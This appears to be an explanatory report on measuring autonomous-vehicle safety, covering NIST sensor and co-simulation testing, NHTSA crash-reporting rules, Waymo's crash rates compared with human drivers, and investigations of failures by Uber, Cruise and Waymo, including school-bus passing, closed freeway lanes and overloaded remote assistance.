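NIST has also tested lidar sensors in the laboratory, using spheres of precisely known size and position. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) reports that targets combining black and retroreflective surfaces could cause a significant loss of data. Retroreflective material, which makes road signs and work vests visible at night, sends light straight back to its source. The researchers also found that errors could come from the software that recorded the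 data and from combining the output of several lidars.

The third part of this work is a co-simulation testbed, which runs several simulators together. CARLA simulates the street, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, drives the car. ns-3 simulates the wireless network, and the Robot Operating System passes messages between the parts. Engineers can disturb one part, for example by delaying a message from the roadside, and measure what the car does. The testbed is a sensible way to study the gap between component scores and system risk because it includes the connections between components. NIST was still developing it in 2024 and planned to replace some simulated parts with real hardware, including a vehicle.

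More than 600 people attended the 2023 workshop where NIST presented these projects. Participants wanted minimum requirements for delay and for the rates of false detections and misses. They also suggested that standards specify outcomes, such as detecting a stop sign 20 metres away, and let developers choose the sensor.

### What these tests leave open

In the experiments on recorded drives, the recording continued the same way whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. Such tests can count correct and false alarms, but they can't establish how many crashes the alarms would have prevented or how many crashes needless stops would have caused.

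In a simulator the car can respond, but only to a world built by programmers. If the simulated rain dims the image without leaving drops on the lens, a detector may pass the test but fail in a real storm. Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues acknowledge that a network simulator alone does not represent the vehicle's motion or physical surroundings, and that testing in simulation may not uncover every problem. To trust the results, engineers would have to run some of the same scenes on a real road or track and check that the car makes the same mistakes.

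Tests on a closed track involve real brakes, sensors and delays, so they are the best way to check the 0.3 seconds in the braking example. But they include few surprises, because engineers know where the dummy pedestrian will appear and usually repeat the run in similar conditions.

*Workshop Report* (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, 2022) summarises NIST's first workshop on the subject. Panellists from several driverless-vehicle companies suggested starting with a known set of test scenarios and adding to it continuously, while accepting that some rare cases would remain untested. They also warned that some safety metrics are too general to test and others too specific to apply everywhere.

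### Turning the measurements into requirements

A standard for risk computed while driving would have to start with a time budget, which should run from the moment an object becomes visible to the moment the brakes take full effect. The budget should apply to slow cases as well as the average, because a car that usually responds in 0.3 seconds but sometimes takes 0.5 will sometimes hit the object in the braking example. It also needs to specify a speed and a detection distance. A car with a 0.3-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² could meet the suggested requirement to detect a stop sign at 20 metres, but it could stop within that distance only from speeds below about 13.8 m/s (31 mph).

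A limit on alarms would need to cover both missed dangers and false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, reports the share of dangerous situations that a monitor catches, the share it misses and the share of safe situations it wrongly rejects. For a car, false alarms should also be reported per hour. If regulators tolerated one needless emergency stop in 10 hours of driving, a monitor checking 10 frames a second could cause only one such stop in 360,000 frames. The monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues gave a false alarm on half of the good frames at its 80% setting.

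The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Slowing down is often less risky than stopping, since a stopped car can itself be a hazard. A car that slows from 15 to 10 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 23.25 to 11.3 metres, and passengers would tolerate that far more often than an emergency stop. A standard could therefore allow frequent alarms if they lead only to mild slowing, but require much stronger evidence for a hard stop in traffic.

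United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already includes a model of a careful human driver that assessors can compare with the system, according to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*.

The time budget would be the easiest part to write under the American requirement for objective tests, since instruments on a track can measure delay and braking. Testers could also measure the response to an alarm if they can trigger it on purpose. The alarm rate is harder to test because it depends on the mix of scenes as well as the monitor. NHTSA could make that test repeatable by using a fixed set of recordings, but developers might then tune their monitors to those recordings. Keeping some recordings secret would reduce that problem, but a manufacturer that has to certify its own cars could no longer run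 the government's test itself.

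## What crash statistics from driverless fleets show

Fleets on public roads can show how often driverless cars crash in ordinary traffic, which recorded drives and simulators can't. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. To compare such a fleet with human drivers, a researcher needs data on its crashes, its mileage, and the crash rate of people driving on similar streets, but federal rules guarantee only the crash data.

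### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 it named 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), including makers of Level 2 driver assistance as well as developers and operators of automated driving systems. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control to a person just before impact.

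A company must report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year.

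Until June 16, 2025, the order covered far more minor incidents, and a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot could count as a crash. NHTSA then added the $1,000 threshold, replaced a one-day deadline with the five-day one and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Now, if a robotaxi stops abruptly and the car behind bumps it, causing $600 of damage and no injuries, nobody has to report it. NHTSA thinks reports of such minor bumps are less likely to help its investigations. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the new version dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that under-report. Because the rules changed, crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable.

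The White House budget office has to approve this kind of data collection. It last gave approval in March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked it to reinstate the approval for another three. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It was still drafting the proposal in July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A company that reports 50 crashes may therefore be safer than one that reports ten. In its May notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable for finding defects, since one strange crash can justify an investigation however far the fleet has driven. But the public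 has to rely on whatever mileage companies choose to publish.

### Waymo's results as its mileage grew

Waymo publishes its mileage, so almost all the useful comparisons are about Waymo. In 2024 its researchers compared 7.1 million driverless miles with police records of human driving. According to Jang's summary, the driverless cars had crashes with a reported injury 80% less often than human drivers, and police-reported crashes 55% less often.

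Insurance claims are another measure, used by Di Lillo and colleagues in a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. They counted third-party liability claims, in which someone else asks the car's insurer to pay. Such claims are more likely when the car may have been at fault, and they don't depend on anyone calling the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, rates 88% and 92% lower than those for human-driven cars.

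An earlier version of that study, over 3.8 million miles, found no injury claims, and the Congressional Research Service repeats the result as a 100% reduction. The larger study implies that human drivers produce about one such claim per million miles, so they would have had only about four over that distance. By the 3/n rule, zero claims in 3.8 million miles rules out only rates above 0.79 per million at 95% confidence, and that limit is about 20% below the human rate.

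The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the federal order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened on private property, had a person driving or weren't really crashes left 736. They then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

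Waymo's cars drove 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there in about half a million miles, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

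Waymo's researchers later studied 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by type of crash. Crashes at intersections fell the most, by 96%, and suspected serious injuries fell by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's published figures now cover the 271.3 million miles to June 2026.

| Miles and source | Outcome | Waymo's count | Below human rate by | 95% interval |
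|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3 million, insurance claims | Property damage | 9 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| 25.3 million, insurance claims | Injury | 2 | 92% | 71% to 99% |
| 50 million, Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable crash | 64 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| 50 million, Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury crash | 14 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| 271.3 million, Waymo | Any reported injury | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
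| 271.3 million, Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| 271.3 million, Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the percentages on Waymo's site. The intervals for those rows and for the insurance claims assume that the human rate is known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, but none comes near zero. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed at about 80% while total mileage grew almost fortyfold, which would be unlikely if the early results had been luck.

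### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

Researchers can get very different answers from the same crash reports. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes of every kind over 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. Anyone who compares the raw federal reports with police statistics is making this same comparison, which is unfair because most people don't call the police over a scratched bumper. If the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes that they were confident someone would report to the police, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. Their published figure of 68% lower also includes crashes that might have been reported, which raises Waymo's rate.

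A subtler error is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the national rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi's report counts one crashed vehicle, so comparing these reports with the crash rate would overstate robotaxis' risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

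The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo adjusts for unreported human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and correcting for that raises a crash rate by 47%. In Phoenix, the correction raises the IIHS benchmark from 1.33 to 1.96, which explains almost the whole difference from Waymo's 1.95, and Los Angeles is similar. In San Francisco, it raises the IIHS benchmark only to 1.87, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

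Geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used county data and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Those tend to be dense, and dense streets have more crashes per mile. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below the IIHS benchmark after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with downtown driving. But it depends on a model of how risk varies across the city, whereas the IIHS benchmark is simple enough for anyone to rebuild.

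Across all cities, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes. Vehicle age matters less than this correction. When Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions in claims fell from 88% and 92% to 86% and 90%.

Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo operates. Speed is harder to match. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more on slow streets, that may explain some of the reduction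 in injuries. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood should remove part of that effect, but there is no mileage data by speed limit to check this.

Unlike a driverless car, a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the improvement.

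The most contested choice is which human drivers to include. All these benchmarks include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that this sets the standard too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than people do doesn't make a fleet "safe", but they defend the average driver as a legitimate comparison. Estimates of what happens when robotaxis replace today's traffic should use today's drivers. A sober, attentive driver might be a better standard for deciding how well a machine ought to drive, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

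### Companies that publish no mileage

IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. It counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Without mileage, these counts don't show which was safer. The order has the same gap for Tesla's robotaxis and for driverless trucks, since it requires their operators to report crashes but not miles. Trucks would also need a new benchmark, because they do much of their driving on freeways, which the existing comparisons exclude.

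Some evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used mileage that companies had reported to California regulators, including about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. It found that Cruise had more crashes per mile than Waymo in San Francisco. Neither fleet exists today as it did then, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that Waymo's record applies to every driverless car.

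Even less data is available for most other AI systems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising number of reported incidents can mean that a system has become more harmful, that more people use it, or that journalists are paying more attention. They find no agreed way to analyse such reports and no validated method for monitoring AI after release. Many researchers rely on press reports, which are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found only 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in a public database covering more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. By comparison, IIHS had 736 crashes from three and a half years of federal reports.

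### Comparing types of crash instead of rates

Researchers can compare the mix of driverless and human crashes without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared federal reports from all companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. If turns across oncoming traffic made up 10% of human crashes, the results imply that they made up between 2.3% and 4.6% of driverless ones. The share of crashes that involved no other road user, such as hitting a pole, was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The results are ranges because Jang used several definitions of a crash serious enough to count.

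These results fit the mileage studies. In the IIHS data, single-vehicle crashes were 6% of Waymo's total and 13% of the human total. The ratio, 0.47, is within Jang's range, though his definition is slightly different. The mix of crashes alone doesn't show how safe a fleet is, because a fleet with twice the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers.

Rear-end collisions allow a stronger inference. When one human driver rear-ends another, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck cars across all such crashes is 1. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they ran into the car ahead about once for every eight times another car ran into them from behind. More driving would raise both counts together, so the method doesn't need mileage data.

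This method assumes that driverless cars aren't unusually likely to be hit. A car that brakes abruptly would be hit from behind more often, so worse driving would improve its ratio. Jang looked for one sign of this, whether driverless cars were more often stationary when struck, and found that they were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. That is mildly reassuring, but a car can brake too hard without stopping. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 183 crashes with injuries, and they fell by only 48%, far less than most other types.

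The study checks the mileage figures more than the companies, because it uses the same crash reports and 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's. Without Waymo, the striking ratio is 0.14, with an interval from zero to 0.45, which suggests that other companies' cars also rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type from the companies' written descriptions, and its labels matched the structured data 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. For turns across traffic, Jang could not measure the errors directly. The labels also tended to follow the companies' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model labeled it that way in only seven, so Jang based the rear-end ratio on the recorded contact points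 instead.

He also cites Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose results seem to show the opposite. They matched automated and human crashes by conditions and found that automated vehicles were about twice as likely to crash while turning and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data mixed driverless systems with driver assistance, so the result may not apply to robotaxis, but neither study rules out a weakness in poor light.

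### What the averages can't settle

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of the cities where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the IIHS comparison, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, so at their rate Waymo would have been in about 1.1 over its 50 million. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have no fatal crashes over that distance a third of the time. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate fatality comparison, which fits the earlier estimate that nearly 300 million miles without a fatal crash would be needed just to show that the cars match human drivers.

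The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths. Driverless cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is very good evidence about serious crashes as a whole, but not about deaths alone.

The crash statistics are also a limited guide to safety in new cities. Waymo has had low injury rates since expanding to Austin and Atlanta, which is encouraging, but none of its five areas gets appreciable snow. Snowy cities could bring hazards that the 271 million miles hardly include.

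Waymo pools crash data from all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Its fleet is now large enough to check versions separately for common crashes. It drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, or 21 million in six weeks. At its usual rate, it would have about 14 injury crashes over that distance. A new version that doubled the rate would have about 28, which chance alone would rarely produce at the usual rate. But a version that made serious crashes ten times as frequent would still have a one-in-ten chance of causing none in those six weeks. Outsiders may be unable to check even for common crashes, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

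A good average can also hide a specific hazard. Suppose five of the 183 injury crashes had come from one fault, such as failing to recognise a road worker's hand-held sign. Fixing it would change the overall reduction only from 82.1% to 82.6%, so someone would have to investigate the crashes one by one to find the fault. Blocking a fire engine doesn't affect the average unless it leads to a collision.

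### The case for relying on the average

Companies reply that average safety determines how many people live or die. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Waymo also estimates that human drivers covering the same distance as its cars would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, makes a similar argument in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

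This assumes that the robotaxi's miles replace human driving. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip adds a small risk without removing any. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could shrink or even reverse the benefit. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, however, total injury crashes would rise only if less than 18% of Waymo's miles replaced human driving. Empty trips between passengers lower that share, but 18% is still a low threshold.

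Koopman and Widen objected that a lower total could hide more deaths among pedestrians. Waymo's injury figures don't show such a shift. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and nine that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. The result for cyclists was less clear in the smaller IIHS sample. Waymo's rate of crashes with them was 19% higher than the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

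The argument from averages is therefore a good reason to let Waymo keep operating where it has this record, but it can't justify expanding a company whose average outsiders can't calculate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey similarly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Fixing a known fault is just as worthwhile when the average is good, since a company can often correct its software while most of the fleet keeps running.

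## What investigations of driverless-car failures found

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because some had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. None had hit anyone, so the problem didn't appear in the crash statistics. Investigators and companies reconstruct such failures one event at a time. Their reports give the order of events and the parts involved, but can't establish how often a failure happens. In several of the best-documented cases, the trouble came from how two or more parts of the system, including people, worked together.

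### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB. Over the next three seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it couldn't detect that she was crossing, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

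When the software classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her and travelling at 44.6 mph. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, but the software was predicting the wrong path for her.

The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had designed the software to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough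 calculation, a 0.3-second delay followed by immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 25 mph.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB's case summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives her distraction as the probable cause. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Further factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

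Some of Uber's decisions were defensible on their own. Holding back the brakes reduces false alarms and is tolerable if an alert person is ready to brake. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events during a drive. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Together, these choices left one person as the only protection against a late detection, although Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

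After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. It removed the one-second delay, restored Volvo's emergency braking and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew what would happen in the scene. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

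### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. Then it lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her and leaving her pinned underneath, as Koopman and Widen describe.

Pulling over clear of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because the software had the wrong information about what the car had hit and where the woman was. A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either. But Koopman and Widen reject Cruise's portrayal of the event as an unforeseeable freak accident, because no car should move off until the person it has just struck has been located.

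California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. The omission matters for risk assessment because a report that described only the first impact would have led investigators to examine the braking instead of the pull-over manoeuvre, which needed the repair.

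By contrast, a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica waited for a person's directions before moving to the kerb. According to the NTSB, it was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit the child and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Waiting for directions blocks a lane but leaves time to check where the victim is.

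### School buses

NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses because of a single media report about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report illegal manoeuvres that don't cause a crash.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to clear the road while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

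The danger came from combining the goal of getting out of a bus's way with the new prediction method. The goal is reasonable, the method may have been more accurate overall, and each could have passed its own tests. Waymo did not explain in the filing how it had tested the two together.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, they installed a fix that made the cars prioritize staying still for the bus over clearing its path. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), though some may have had other causes. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus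 hours, but Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the Bay Area entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

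Those 13 entries happened on only three days. Like the road worker's sign, a single badly marked closure can cause a failure in every car that passes. An assessor who treated the entries as 13 independent failures would therefore be too confident in the underlying rate estimated from the record.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. The repair improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and slowed cars that detected they might be in one. Waymo also made better use of advance information about closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25.

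Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three cars entered a closed section on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways effective November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state did this by changing Waymo's permit, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

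The June repair may still have reduced how often cars entered closed lanes, even though some did so afterward. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars passed correctly. The later entries show how hard it is to verify a repair for a rare failure. Suppose cars enter a closed lane at one in every 10,000 closures they pass. If engineers changed nothing and then tested the cars at 1,000 closures, they would see no failures about 90% of the time.

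Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One was a new recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars, and Waymo was still working on the final repair at the end of the month. It filed the other because cars had failed to stay stopped for police officers' hand signals, a fault that closely resembles the earlier hypothetical case of a road worker with a hand-held sign. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the hand-signal fault before filing.

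The flood recall involved only one event, on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Better detection would not have helped, because the failure was in how the car responded to the water.

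That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Shared software has this advantage over human drivers, since no city could retrain thousands of them so quickly. But the interim repair depended on weather information and maps, so a car could still encounter deep water if the forecast missed a storm. In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

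### When remote staff give the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, two months after Waymo corrected its school-bus software, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

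The November software correction could not have prevented this, because the car did stop. An agent over a thousand miles away then wrongly answered no, which overrode the car's correct behaviour. The NTSB has not determined why. The cause might have been a poor camera view, a confusing question or carelessness, and each would need a different remedy. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to the radio company Audacy.

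In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four before the Waymo car and one after it. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally.

### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance also has a weakness that appears only when many cars need help at once. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco that was attributed to an overloaded mobile network. A concert had drawn a crowd, but the concert had nothing to do with the street where the cars stopped. In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals.

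On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Requests surged, the staff fell behind and cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently succeeded. Afterwards, the company began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would need less confirmation.

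An example with invented numbers shows how a service that normally works well can fail this badly. Suppose 500 cars each need help about once every 50 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute. If each request takes one minute to handle and the company has 15 staff on duty, 10 of them are busy on average. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about one second.

During a power cut, each car meets far more junctions where it needs confirmation, and now asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving. The 15 staff can still answer only 15 requests a minute. Each answer sends a car off for 10 minutes, so about 15 × 10 = 150 cars are moving at any moment. The other 350 are standing still. With N cars, c staff, handling time h and driving time T between requests, the general formula for an overloaded service is:

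cars stopped = N − cT/h

Dividing the 350 stopped cars by 15 answers a minute gives an average stop of 23 minutes. About 220 cars are already stopped after 10 minutes.

| Staff on duty in the power cut | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 350 | 23 minutes |
| 30 | 200 | 7 minutes |
| 60 | 45 | 1 minute |

Doubling the staff would still leave 200 cars in the road. Reducing the number of requests would work better. If the cars could handle four out of five of these junctions without help, they would be back to one request every 50 minutes, and the original 15 staff would be enough. The company would then rely on the software in cases where it had previously wanted a person to check.

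The example leaves out several factors that would make the problem worse. Stopped cars block other traffic, including other robotaxis, and staff may take longer over an unfamiliar scene. A power cut can also weaken the mobile network that carries the requests.

The company could meet an annual target of answering 99% of requests within a minute even if most of its cars were stuck for an entire evening. The staff would answer about 5.3 million requests in a normal year, and the 5,400 they would answer during a six-hour power cut are about 0.1% of that total. To assess the risk, engineers need to know the largest number of cars that could request help at once and how long the staff would take to clear the queue.

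Little public information exists for checking that. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote staff, as School Bus Fleet reported.

### Emergency scenes

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, who also describe cars dragging downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. None of the interference incidents definitely led to an injury, but firefighters had to deal with the cars while responding to emergencies. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country, and a citywide average would hide that concentration.

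In its July 8 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases.

The letter doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of functional insufficiency in ISO 21448. A car might drive through a line of flares because nobody specified that it should stop for them, or because it can't detect them reliably. The first problem needs a new requirement, while the second may need better sensors or more training data.

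If emergency scenes are called ordinary, a company using ISO 21448 can't reasonably treat them as surprises to be discovered on the road. But as Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. A developer who agreed with the letter still wouldn't know how many blocked ambulances would be too many.

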